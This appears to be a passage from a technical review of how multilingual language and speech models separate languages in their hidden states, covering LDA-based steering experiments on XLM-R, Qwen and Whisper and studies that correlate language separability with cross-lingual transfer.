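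Separability was measured by the held-out error of a linear probe, which stayed below 1%. Discrimination was tested by taking two recordings in one language and a third in the other, and checking whether the two in the same language were closer together. The error rate was 27.0%, where chance is 50%. Segregation was the probability that a point's neighbours share its language, with nearer neighbours counting for more. It was 0.51, where 0.5 means the languages are fully mixed. Three widely used multilingual speech encoders gave similar results.

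Discrimination falls between separability and clustering. It depends on distances, so a single small language coordinate isn't enough to make the error low, but it compares randomly chosen recordings instead of the nearest ones. In the example with 101 coordinates, the discrimination error would be 49%, even though a linear rule makes almost no mistakes.

Training could change one property without much effect on another. Adding a language classifier to the first stage of HuBERT's training cut the discrimination error from 27.0% to 5.2% but raised segregation only from 0.51 to 0.52. Using the classifier in both stages cut the error to 2.5% and raised segregation to 0.57. A linear probe could hardly have detected these changes, because its error was already close to zero.

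Some of the contrast between discrimination and segregation may come from how de Seyssel and colleagues measured them. They computed discrimination on averages over whole recordings and segregation on single speech sounds, where the difference between a vowel and a consonant is probably much larger than the difference between languages. This doesn't explain the whole contrast, because averaging over recordings raised the original model's segregation to at most 0.55. The segregation score also depends on how neighbours are weighted, and it approaches 0.5 however the languages are arranged if distant points count almost as much as near ones.

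A comparable test on XLM-R would measure all three properties on the same sentence vectors from one layer. It could measure separability by the accuracy of a linear probe, clustering by the share of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours that are in its own language, and dominance by η². Excluding a sentence's translations from its neighbours, as Kim and colleagues did, would keep shared meaning from hiding a preference for the same language. With 88 equally represented languages, a neighbour share near 1.1% would be no better than chance and would mean no clustering, even if the probe were right every time.

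## Whether the model uses these directions

Separability, clustering and dominance describe the encoder's hidden states, but they don't show whether later layers depend on the language directions. LDA could identify every token's language correctly, and the model might still produce the same output if a researcher shifted the language clusters so that they overlapped.

### Readable but unused

In the invented encoder with 101 coordinates, the last coordinate separates Finnish from Swahili almost perfectly. Suppose that all later layers, including the output layer, give this coordinate a weight of zero. Changing it could then not affect any prediction. It would still show up in an LDA plot of every later layer, because each layer adds its update to the state it receives and so passes on the unused coordinate.

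Whisper is a speech recogniser whose encoder turns sound into vectors and whose decoder turns the vectors into text. Yanuka and colleagues gave it clips that joined about four seconds of speech in one language to about four seconds in another. A probe on the encoder gave each half's own language an average score of 0.88 out of 1, so the vectors still marked both languages. But the decoder outputs a single language token for the whole clip, and in 218 of 286 clips it produced no text for the half in the other language.

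Information can also go unused because the task doesn't need it. For example, Han and colleagues' image-caption models matched images with captions about equally well after losing their language information.

### Editing a hidden state

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses these directions. A researcher runs a text through the model up to some layer, replaces each hidden state x with an edited state x′, runs the remaining layers with their usual weights, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. The two runs differ only in the edit, so any difference in output comes from it.

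An edit with no effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because later layers may recompute it from the context. In the phoneme recognisers that Yanuka and colleagues studied, editing only the early layers changed the results very little. Editing any single layer had at most 75% of the effect of editing several in a row.

An edit with a large effect can also be misleading. It may push the hidden states to values that no real text would produce, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to normal processing.

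### Three projections of XLM-R

Chang and colleagues first tested which parts of a hidden state XLM-R needs to predict words. They measured perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probability. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. For each of 88 languages, they edited the hidden states at one layer and divided the new perplexity by the original. A ratio of 1 means the edit did not change perplexity.

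They described language A by its mean μ_A and a matrix V_A, whose columns are the directions in which A's hidden states vary most. Projecting a state x onto this single-language subspace gives

V_A V_Aᵀ(x − μ_A) + μ_A,

which keeps the part of x along A's directions and sets the rest to A's mean. They then projected A's states onto the subspace of another language B, and finally onto B's subspace after moving it so that it passed through A's mean.

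| Projection of language A's states | Part of x that remains | Rest set to | Perplexity in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto A's subspace | Along A's directions | A's mean | Rises slightly |
| Onto B's subspace | Along B's directions | B's mean | Rises substantially |
| Onto B's subspace, moved to A's mean | Along B's directions | A's mean | In middle layers, only moderately higher than in the first row |

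The first result shows that XLM-R can do without more than half of the dimensions in which a language's states vary, provided that the mean stays right. The other two edits keep exactly the same part of x. They differ only by a constant,

(I − V_B V_Bᵀ)(μ_A − μ_B),

which is the part of the mean difference that lies outside B's directions. Correcting this constant removed much of the damage, and the gap between the two edits tended to widen in deeper layers. XLM-R's predictions therefore depend on where a language's mean lies as well as on how its states vary.

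This is evidence that the model uses these directions, but not yet that it uses them to represent language. Moving the states equally far in a meaningless direction might also raise perplexity. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the high perplexity on B's subspace may reflect only the distance between the two means.

### From one language's words to another's

Their second experiment measured a more specific outcome, the language of the predicted tokens. They defined a language's vocabulary as the tokens with a frequency of at least one in a million in its web text, excluding tokens common to nearly all languages. The vocabularies had between 3,000 and 24,000 tokens. They then edited the states of language A in three ways, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over the layers.

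The first edit, a mean shift, adds μ_B − μ_A to every state. It substantially increased the share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary. The second edit, projection onto B's subspace, had a similar effect, perhaps partly because it includes part of the mean shift. The projection replaces each state's component outside B's subspace with that of B's mean, so on average it moves A's states by the part of μ_B − μ_A that lies outside the subspace.

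The third edit combined the two:

x′ = V_B V_Bᵀ(x − μ_A) + μ_B.

The edit raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language from 10% to 47% and cut the share in the original language from 75% to 21%. Before the edit, XLM-R almost never predicted a word from outside the language of the text, so the 10% comes from overlap between vocabularies. Results varied widely between language pairs.

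An arbitrary disturbance is very unlikely to have produced this result. It might have stopped XLM-R from predicting words of language A, but it would not have favoured language B, whose vocabulary would receive about 5% of predictions at random. However, the result doesn't show that the predictions kept their meaning, because any frequent token of B counts as a success. It also doesn't separate the effect of language from that of script. Shifting English towards Russian might produce mostly Cyrillic tokens, many of which also belong to Bulgarian, so counting the tokens from a third language in the same script would help.

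The experiment supports the LDA interpretation only indirectly, because Chang and colleagues plotted the LDA axes but never edited states along them. A mean shift changes the average LDA score wᵀx for language A to wᵀμ_B, the average for real text in B. But it does the same to every other linear readout, so the experiment can't show which one the later layers use.

In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the language means differ by δ = (1, 0) and the LDA axis is (1, −0.9). One model's next layer might respond only to the first coordinate, x₁, and another's to the LDA score, x₁ − 0.9x₂. Adding δ increases both quantities by 1, so both models would switch language. Adding (0.9, 1) instead would distinguish the models, because it increases the first coordinate by 0.9 but leaves the LDA score unchanged.

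### Steering a decoder with LDA

*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses LDA to edit hidden states in the decoder Qwen2.5-0.5B. The method uses 100 LDA axes fitted to sentence vectors from the middle layer. For each language, it averages the sentence vectors' projections onto these axes to get a language vector of 100 numbers. It then sets a number to zero if a linear classifier trained on the projections gives that component almost no weight for that language.

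A pseudo-inverse, which reverses a projection as far as possible, then converts each vector back to a vector of 896 numbers. To switch from English to Indonesian, the method subtracts the English vector from the Indonesian one, multiplies the difference by a strength α and adds the result to each token's state in the middle layer. The method can do this while the model processes the prompt, while the model generates the answer, or both.

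The main test measures language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language. The prompts were in English and asked for an answer in one of 14 other languages. The pass rate combines the share of answers with every line in the right language and a score for stray words in the wrong language.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base model | α | Pass rate | Lines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 29.41 | 19.75 | 73.45 |
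| Five examples in the prompt | – | 56.78 | 50.63 | 76.16 |
| Edit during the prompt | 0.8 | 65.71 | 66.41 | 74.24 |
| Edit during generation | 0.6 | 71.35 | 80.46 | 67.67 |
| Edit during both | 0.5 | 78.93 | 85.08 | 77.15 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the line score, because many more answers had every line in the requested language. The instruction-tuned version of the model gained less, rising from 63.00 to 81.51, because it already answered in the requested language more often. α was chosen by its score on the same benchmark, which favours the method a little, but the neighbouring strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 also gave pass rates above 75.

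However, adding more of a language's vector doesn't always produce more of that language in the output. At α = 1, with the edit applied throughout, the base model's pass rate fell back to 52.51. When the prompt was already in the target language, there was no source language to subtract, so the method added only the target's vector. At α = 0.5, this lowered the pass rate from 65.27 to 59.98.

Text in the right language can also be of very poor quality. On another set of English questions, which didn't request a particular language, an automatic identifier classified at least 99% of the instruction-tuned model's shifted answers as Thai. Native speakers rated 30 samples per condition on a scale from 1 to 5.

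| Prompt and answer | Naturalness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian to Indonesian, no edit | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| English to Indonesian, edited | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Thai to Thai, no edit | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| English to Thai, edited | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The Thai answers scored close to the lowest possible rating on all three measures. This is partly because the model has only half a billion parameters and writes poor Thai even from Thai prompts. But the edit also made the Thai answers worse, whereas it improved the Indonesian ones. The paper's conclusion that the method preserves meaning holds for some languages but not for Thai.

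### Where the pseudo-inverse points

The vector that this method adds is not the difference between the language means. Let the columns of W be the LDA axes, and let v be the difference between the two languages' vectors of 100 numbers. The pseudo-inverse returns

u = W(WᵀW)⁻¹v.

For any v, u is a weighted sum of the columns of W, so it lies in the span of the LDA axes. The mean difference δ generally lies outside that span, in the span of the axes' patterns.

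If the method set no components to zero, v would equal Wᵀδ, and u would be the orthogonal projection of δ onto the span of the axes. It is the shortest vector that changes the LDA scores by the same amount as δ does. In the example with two coordinates,

u = (1, −0.9)/1.81 = (0.55, −0.50).

This moves the first coordinate only about half as far as switching to real Indonesian text would, and it also moves the second coordinate, where the languages don't differ. Both vectors change the LDA score by exactly 1, so an LDA classifier couldn't distinguish the two edits, but the later layers of a model might.

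This makes the method's success more informative about LDA than a mean shift's would be. The shift u contains only the part of the language difference that the LDA axes capture, and it was enough to change the output language. The natural comparison is to shift by the remaining part, δ − u, which is (0.45, 0.50) in the example and leaves every LDA score unchanged. If this shift changed the output language as effectively as u does, the later layers would be using differences that LDA does not capture.

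Two details of the method make the test less clear. It keeps 100 of the 203 possible axes and sets some components to zero, so u doesn't reproduce the full change in LDA scores. It also fits the axes to averages over sentences but applies the shift to single tokens, which vary in other ways.

### Interference between languages in speech

The most thorough interventions come from speech. Yanuka and colleagues studied what they call phonological interference. When a recording switches between French and English, a recogniser may transcribe the English "r" in "right" as a French one, although it transcribes the word correctly when given the English part alone. They measured how often a model preserves unshared phonemes, which exist in only one of the two languages. They tested two recognisers, POWSM and PhoneticXeus, and a speech generator, CosyVoice3.

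Their language subspace comes from whitened language means, so it is the LDA subspace. With the leading k directions of the whitened means as the columns of V, the part of a hidden state h that belongs to this subspace is

proj(h) = S_w^(1/2) V Vᵀ S_w^(−1/2) h.

The right-hand half of the formula computes the LDA scores of h, because the columns of S_w^(−1/2)V are the LDA axes. The left-hand half turns these scores into a vector along the patterns, which are the columns of S_w^(1/2)V. The edit therefore measures h along the axes and changes it along the patterns, as LEACE does, and avoids the mismatch that the pseudo-inverse introduces.

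To steer speech in language A towards language B, they replaced this part of each state with the corresponding part of B's mean c_B:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(c_B).

They did this at several consecutive blocks, on recordings in a single language, and compared the result with the results of three other edits. The table shows how much recall fell for the unshared phonemes.

| Edit | POWSM | PhoneticXeus | CosyVoice3 |
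|---|---|---|---|
| Towards B, all 15 directions | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Towards B, only the direction from A to B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Towards the average of all 16 languages | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Random 15-dimensional subspace, same size of shift | 0.03 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.03 |
| Recall before any edit | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Recall of the phonemes that both languages share fell much less, by 0.11 to 0.23, so the edit did not simply break the models. It also introduced phonemes from the target language, B. In POWSM, phonemes specific to B rose by 7.3 per 100 phonemes of output. Steering towards a third language removed just as many of A's unshared phonemes but added almost none of B's.

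The effect on CosyVoice3 was weaker, and the table omits four target languages, including Korean and Vietnamese, for which the model's speech degenerated. The edited audio was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as the original. Even a carefully built edit can thus take a model outside its normal range.

### Seven directions to read, one to steer

A probe needed only the first seven directions to give the correct language a score of at least 0.94. Steering with the first eight produced only 72% of the effect of steering with all fifteen. Yanuka and colleagues conclude that classifying the language takes fewer directions than reproducing interference.

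That doesn't necessarily mean that a language switch is spread over many dimensions, because the single direction from A to B gave 97% of the full effect. The two results could both hold if the leading directions separate the 16 languages as a whole rather than any particular pair. A classifier succeeds when states are closer to their own language's mean than to the others, even if the directions miss much of the distance between two means. Steering with those directions then moves a state only part of the way to B, while a direction chosen for one pair covers the whole distance.

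The algebra also limits what the experiment can show about whitening. The difference c_B − c_A lies in the span of the patterns, so proj leaves it unchanged when k = 15, and the average change to A's states is

proj(c_B − c_A) = c_B − c_A.

On average, the full LDA edit is a mean shift. The only difference is that it also removes each frame's variation along the 15 axes. Its success is therefore not evidence that LDA finds a better steering direction than the means do.

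Whitening does affect how much else the edit changes. Yanuka and colleagues tried a version that projects orthogonally onto the unwhitened mean differences, which would also shift the average state by c_B − c_A. It removed slightly more unshared phonemes but did more damage to shared ones. In POWSM, the relative loss of shared phonemes was 37% of the loss of unshared ones without whitening and 29% with it.

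### Repairing an error instead of causing one

Steering shows that the models respond to these directions, and a second experiment shows that the directions contribute to ordinary errors. Yanuka and colleagues took recordings that switch languages and encoded each one twice, once as a whole and once in two-second windows. They then replaced only the language coordinates of the whole-recording encoding with those from the windows, so that the estimate of the language came from nearby speech.

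PhoneticXeus's recall of unshared phonemes had fallen by 0.51 when bilingual speakers read sentences that mix English with another language. The repair reduced this fall to 0.21, and in POWSM it reduced the fall from 0.45 to 0.29. The same operation through a random subspace changed almost nothing, and the repair hardly affected error rates on speech in a single language. The new coordinates come from the model's own encoding of the same speech, so the effect is less likely to come from unnatural hidden states.

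The subspace had to be fitted to the languages being tested. One fitted to nine other languages worked no better than a random subspace. When both languages of a pair were left out of the fit, the subspace contained only 4% to 15% of the direction between them. An intervention may therefore fail because its subspace was fitted to the wrong languages.

In Whisper, these directions influence which language token the decoder outputs, but they matter little once that token is fixed. Steering the encoder towards language B lowered the probability of the correct language token from 0.96 to about 0.52 and raised that of B's token by 0.20. In 28% of recordings, the decoder output B's token and produced a transcript in B. When the researchers supplied the correct token, the transcript stayed in the original language and its character error rate rose by only 0.02.

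### Overwriting single coordinates

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* steers decoders without LDA, by overwriting 400 coordinates of the hidden state (8% to 10% of it) in one layer. It picks the coordinates whose averages over about 50 sentences differ most, either between English and the target language in the last layer or between a middle layer and the last. It sets each one to the target language's last-layer average for that coordinate, multiplied by a strength α.

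The prompt asked the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. With the edit, Llama 2 answered in the intended language 91% to 97% of the time, averaged over five languages. Aya 23 did so only 56% to 62% of the time. As the number of coordinates rose, the smaller Llama 2 answered in the intended language more often, but its translations got worse.

The edit hurt question answering more. On English questions, the smaller Llama 2 model had an F1 score of 51 and the larger one had 68. When the edit made them answer in German, Spanish or Chinese, their scores fell to about 20 and 27. Some of the fall comes from the task, since the models could no longer copy the answer from the English passage. A rival method that edits neurons also did badly, scoring about 23 on both models.

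The chosen coordinates are less language-specific than their name implies. In the smaller Llama 2, Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 coordinates, and the least similar pair shared 88. Two random sets of 400 from the model's 4,096 coordinates would share about 39. The method selects coordinates by comparing a middle layer with the last one, so it would also select coordinates that change with depth in every language. Overwriting 400 random coordinates would show how much the selection matters, but the paper compares its method only with neuron edits.

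Shifting a representation along the LDA axes, shifting it along the mean difference, or replacing the values of 400 coordinates can each switch the language. All three edits could work simply because they share a component that affects the later layers. Successful steering therefore shows that an edit changes something the model uses, but not that the model represents language in the form the researcher chose.

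### Controls that narrow the explanation

Several further edits would narrow down what a successful LDA edit means. The second column gives the conclusion if an edit changes the output as much as the LDA edit does.

| Control | What an equal effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random shift of equal length | The model reacts to disturbance in general |
| Difference between the language means | LDA offers no advantage for steering |
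| Part of the mean difference that no LDA axis detects | Later layers use differences that LDA misses |
| Shift towards a third language | The edit suppresses the source language without selecting the target |

Comparing against random directions matters most when the outcome is damage, such as higher perplexity or lost phonemes, because many disturbances cause damage. It matters less when the outcome is text in one particular language. Two shifts of the same length can differ greatly in how many within-language standard deviations they cover, so it would be safer to match the length once in the original space and once after whitening. A harder control would shift the states by the difference between two topics in the same language, scaled to the same length, because real text varies along that direction, unlike a random one.

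*Language Surgery* compares its edit mainly with prompting, which shows that the method is useful. For any claim about LDA in particular, the right comparison is with mean differences. Shifting by the mean difference at the same layer, with the best α for that shift, would show whether the LDA step contributes anything.

Removing the language information tests whether the later layers depend on it when they process ordinary text, whereas adding a language vector shows only that they can respond to it. In the speech study, the edit towards the average of all 16 languages removed this information and made the recognisers lose nearly half of their unshared phonemes. But real speech rarely produces such an average, so some of the loss may come from the unusual state rather than from the missing language information.

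For text encoders, the closest evidence from removal is an experiment on mBERT by Gonen and colleagues, but they removed the language subspace from the output vocabulary as well as the hidden states. A similar test of LDA on XLM-R would remove the 87 language dimensions at layer eight, using the axes to measure each component and the patterns to subtract it, and then count how many predicted words are still in the language of the text. If nearly all of them were, either the later layers do not depend on the language information at layer eight or they can recover it from what remains. Repeating the removal at every later layer would help distinguish these explanations.

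## Whether separability predicts transfer between languages

If a model keeps two languages apart in its hidden states, it might also process them separately, so what it learns about a task in one language would transfer poorly to the other. Under this hypothesis, the more clearly a language separates from English, the worse a model trained on the task in English should do in that language.

Linear separability between languages doesn't by itself guarantee poor transfer. Suppose a classifier trained on English gives each hidden state x the score aᵀx + b, and the states of another language differ from the English ones only by a constant shift δ. Every score then changes by aᵀδ. If δ is perpendicular to a, this change is zero and transfer is perfect, however long δ is. Separation therefore harms transfer only along directions that the classifier uses. In the invented encoder with 101 coordinates,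 a classifier that uses only the hundred content coordinates would work equally well in Finnish and Swahili, even though a threshold on the remaining coordinate separates the two languages.

### More axes than LDA allows

*Correlations Between Multilingual Language Model Geometry and Crosslingual Transfer Performance* (Shah, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis on mBERT, XLM-R and mDeBERTa-V3. The last is a later encoder with the same number of layers and dimensions as the other two but a different training task. The study used about 13,000 token vectors in each of 26 languages, taken from layers 3, 8 and 11.

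They wanted to rank all 768 dimensions by how well they separate languages, but LDA stops at 25 axes for 26 languages. Their procedure uses LDA repeatedly:

1. Fit LDA to the token vectors X and keep only the first axis, scaled to length one, as the first column of a matrix V.
2. Subtract each vector's projection onto the axes found so far, which leaves X − VVᵀX.
3. Fit LDA to the remainder, make its first axis perpendicular to the earlier ones, scale it to length one and add it to V.
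4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V has 768 columns.

The procedure can continue past 25 axes because an LDA axis is a filter, and projecting it out leaves part of the mean differences behind. The 26 means span 25 dimensions. Removing axes lowers that number only if some combination of the removed axes lies in the span of the mean differences, which is generally not the case for LDA. After k rounds, the means therefore still span 25 of the remaining 768 − k dimensions, until fewer than 25 remain. If the encoder's within-language variance is the same in every direction, however, the axes do lie in that span, and nothing separates the languages after the 25th axis is removed.

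In the earlier example with two languages and two correlated coordinates, LDA can produce only one axis, but this procedure finds two, with separations of 2.29 and 0.49 standard deviations. Both separations come from the same difference between the language means, so counting the axes that still separate languages would overstate how many dimensions language takes up.

Shah and colleagues score each axis v by the ratio

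F_v = Σ_L n_L(c_L − μ)² / Σ_L Σᵢ (x_{L,i} − c_L)²,

where x_{L,i} is the projection of token i of language L, n_L is the number of tokens, c_L is the language's mean projection and μ is the overall mean. They call this the F-statistic from analysis of variance, but the printed formula omits the degrees of freedom. The usual F divides the numerator by the number of languages minus one, here 25, and the denominator by the number of tokens minus the number of languages, here about 338,000. The printed ratio is therefore about 13,500 times too small. With equal samples it is LDA's own ratio J divided by 26.

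A constant factor doesn't affect the ranking or the correlations, but it does affect the significance test. The usual F needs to reach only about 1.5 for a p-value of 0.05. With this many tokens, F reaches 1.5 when language explains about 0.01% of the variance along an axis, so an axis can be statistically significant and still separate the languages very poorly.

mBERT had the highest scores on the leading axes, while XLM-R had higher scores than mBERT on the later ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that mBERT may concentrate language information in fewer axes. But the later scores also depend on how unevenly the hidden states vary within a language, since that determines how much of the mean difference each projection leaves behind. The two encoders may differ in this respect instead.

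### Seventy-two correlations

To measure transfer, Shah and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 English sentences and tested it on 400 sentences in each of the other 25 languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with an average F1 score of 0.69, and named entity recognition, with an average of 0.63. They correlated the F1 scores with four measures.

Centroid distance is the distance between the target language's mean and the English mean. Covariance distance compares the shapes of the two languages' clouds and is zero if the shapes are identical. The other two measures use the new axes. Isolation divides each axis's F for all languages by its F without the target language, then adds up the 768 results. Pairwise separability divides each axis's F for English and the target language alone by its F for all languages, then adds up the results.

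The table gives the range of correlations over three layers and two tasks. The hypothesis predicts negative values.

| Measure | mBERT | XLM-R | mDeBERTa-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | −0.70 to −0.31 | −0.54 to −0.25 | −0.40 to 0.04 |
| Covariance distance | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.28 to −0.04 | −0.27 to 0.26 |
| Isolation | −0.57 to −0.47 | −0.60 to −0.03 | −0.56 to −0.07 |
| Pairwise separability | −0.66 to −0.57 | −0.66 to −0.49 | −0.64 to −0.03 |

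Of the 72 correlations, 43 were weaker than 0.50. Pairwise separability was the most consistent measure, but in mDeBERTa-V3 its correlation with transfer was stronger than 0.50 only once, for tagging at layer 11. Centroid distance gave the strongest correlation, −0.70 for tagging at layer 8 of mBERT, but was almost unrelated to transfer in the first two layers tested in mDeBERTa-V3. Covariance distance predicted transfer worst, which suggests that differences between means matter more for transfer than differences in shape.

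Each correlation uses only 25 languages. For a correlation of −0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to −0.27, so most of the differences between measures could be due to chance. The paper's significance marks don't help, because a correlation of −0.51 is marked and one of −0.65 is not, though both use the same number of languages. With a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests, a correlation would need an absolute value of about 0.63 to be significant, and nine meet that threshold.

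Pairwise separability also has a design weakness because it weights all 768 axes equally, so the first 25 supply only 3% of the terms in its sum. On many of the later axes, both F values are probably close to zero, so their ratio may be mostly noise. A simpler measure would be the distance between two languages' means after whitening.

### Neighbourhoods in decoders

Holmström and colleagues compared models instead of languages. They fine-tuned their 21 decoders on English data for five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and averaged each model's scores in up to nine other languages. They correlated this transfer score with four measures of how much a model's languages share a representation.

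Neighbourhood overlap measures how much languages mix among nearest neighbours. Neuron correlation measures how closely each coordinate's values match across translations. Gaussian dominance is the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own language's, after a PCA step that can discard the language information. The fourth measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

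| Measure | Correlation with transfer | With model size held fixed | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.014 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.40 |
| Gaussian dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | p = 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | p = 0.93 |

The last column comes from a test that shuffles the transfer scores among models of the same family, because these models share their architecture and most of their training data. A correlation across all 21 models may therefore reflect little more than differences between the five families. Only neighbourhood overlap passed this test. Even so, it showed no relationship with transfer within the XGLM family (−0.10), and its overall correlation fell to 0.78 without the OPT models, which were trained mostly on English.

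In an analysis closer to that of Shah and colleagues, Holmström and colleagues also tested whether, within one model, languages that overlap more with others receive better transfer. They did in 20 of the 21 models, with a median correlation of 0.68. Controlling for the word pieces that a language shares with English barely changed the result. But neuron correlation with English predicted transfer about as well, with a median of 0.77, so neighbourhood overlap has an advantage mainly in comparisons between models.

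Neighbourhood overlap measures clustering, not separability. Linear probes on the full hidden states identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model, while the transfer scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. Probe accuracy varies too little to explain that range. The overlap score varies more, from 0.09 to 0.70, but a classifier trained on English is more likely to work on another language if that language's states lie among the English ones. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity between the measure and the outcome may explain part of the correlation. They didn't test encoders, so their results don't show whether separability predicts transfer in mBERT or XLM-R.

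### Relatives of English and languages with more data

German resembles English in grammar and vocabulary. That could bring the two languages' hidden states closer together and also make an English tagger work better on German, without either effect causing the other. If relatedness to English had a correlation of −0.8 with separability and 0.75 with transfer, these two links alone would produce a correlation of −0.60 between separability and transfer, about what Shah and colleagues found in mBERT and XLM-R. They report no correlations with relatedness held fixed, and 13 of their 25 target languages are Indo-European, like English.

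Relatedness does predict transfer. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) finds that syntactic similarity is the best predictor for tagging and parsing, while overlap in three-character or three-word sequences is best for one kind of topic classification. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) predicted transfer among 24 languages from grammatical and other typological features alone. For languages left out of the fit, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.705 with measured transfer. A model without these features reached 0.62, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real.

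The amount of training data is another possible common cause. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), a study of tasks that depend on word senses, finds that a language's share of the pretraining text correlates strongly with accuracy when that language is the transfer target. Syntactic similarity had a weaker effect and was highly correlated with the amount of text. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) cites Wu and Dredze's earlier finding that, in tagging, entity recognition and parsing, mBERT transfers much worse to languages with little pretraining data. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Models* (Shah, Chandak and Suri, 2023) reports that three multilingual models represent such languages less well.

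Relatedness and scarce data can push the correlation between separability and transfer in opposite directions. In the decoders that Marinov and colleagues studied, the directions between languages were less distinct both for close relatives and for underrepresented languages. Both kinds of language would therefore be weakly separated, but a close relative of English would transfer well, as the hypothesis predicts, while a language with little data would transfer poorly. The correlation a study finds may therefore depend on how many languages of each kind it includes.

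### Changing the separation

Changing how well a model separates languages and then measuring transfer avoids some of these problems. In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English while also training it to prevent a classifier from identifying the language. One method, gradient reversal, updates mBERT's weights in the direction that makes the classifier worse. The other rewards mBERT when the classifier spreads its predictions evenly over all the languages.

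| Training | Tagging (F1) | Inference (F1) | Language identification after inference training (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 59.6 | 66.3 | 97.2 |
| With gradient reversal | 53.5 | 62.2 | 1.5 |
| With evenly spread guesses | 56.8 | 62.1 | 54.3 |

The inference task asks whether one sentence follows from another. The last column tests language identification on separate Wikipedia text. Task scores fell when the language was hidden, but they should have risen if separation had been holding transfer back. Part of the fall may come from slower training, because the runs that hid the language used mBERT learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than the other runs did. An earlier paper, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), also used gradient reversal and found that language identification got much worse while results on other tasks stayed the same.

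Ordinary fine-tuning seemed to remove language information without any such pressure. After fine-tuning on English tagging, the language classifier's score on the tagging data fell from 78.3 to 0.3. But a classifier that always predicts the same language would score about 0.2 if the 33 languages were equally common. Tanti and colleagues had reused settings chosen for the tagger, so the language classifier may have failed to learn.

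Realignment trains an encoder to give matching words in translated sentences similar vectors. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) found that existing alignment correlates significantly with transfer, but that realignment improves transfer only in some cases. Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignFreeze*, also found mixed results with XLM-R. Realignment clearly improved tagging in 11 of 34 languages and worsened it in one. It helped entity recognition in eight languages and hurt it in eight, and it hurt inference in eight of twelve. Freezing the lower six layers during realignment raised the number of languages with better tagging to 18 and left none worse, so some of the harm probably comes from disturbing what those layers had learned.

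Increasing the separation between languages can even help, at least in speech. When de Seyssel and colleagues added a language classifier to the first stage of training their English-French encoder, errors in telling speech sounds apart fell from 11.6% to 10.4%. Accuracy on a vocabulary test rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, whereas with shuffled language labels it was 51.5%. These scores measure how well the model learned its two training languages, not how well a task transfers between them, but they are evidence against the idea that separating languages is harmful in itself.

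Two languages can share nearly the same subspace even when a classifier doesn't transfer between them, so separation measures can miss the failure. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a small one-layer network on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112, written in two artificial "languages" with no tokens in common. When the network learned only addition (starting again from 0 after 112), both languages encoded their answers in nearly the same subspace, with an overlap of 0.94 out of 1, but the vectors for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine of only 0.015. A classifier trained in one language to recognise sums equal to zero did no better than chance in the other.

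Addition alone doesn't determine which numbers correspond, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant leaves all the equations true. When the network also had to learn which of two numbers is larger, only one matching remained possible. The average cosine rose to 0.84 and transfer accuracy to 78%, while the overlap of the subspaces hardly changed. In this model, transfer depended on whether the same answer had similar vectors in both languages. No measure that uses only the language labels, such as the distance between language means, can detect that.
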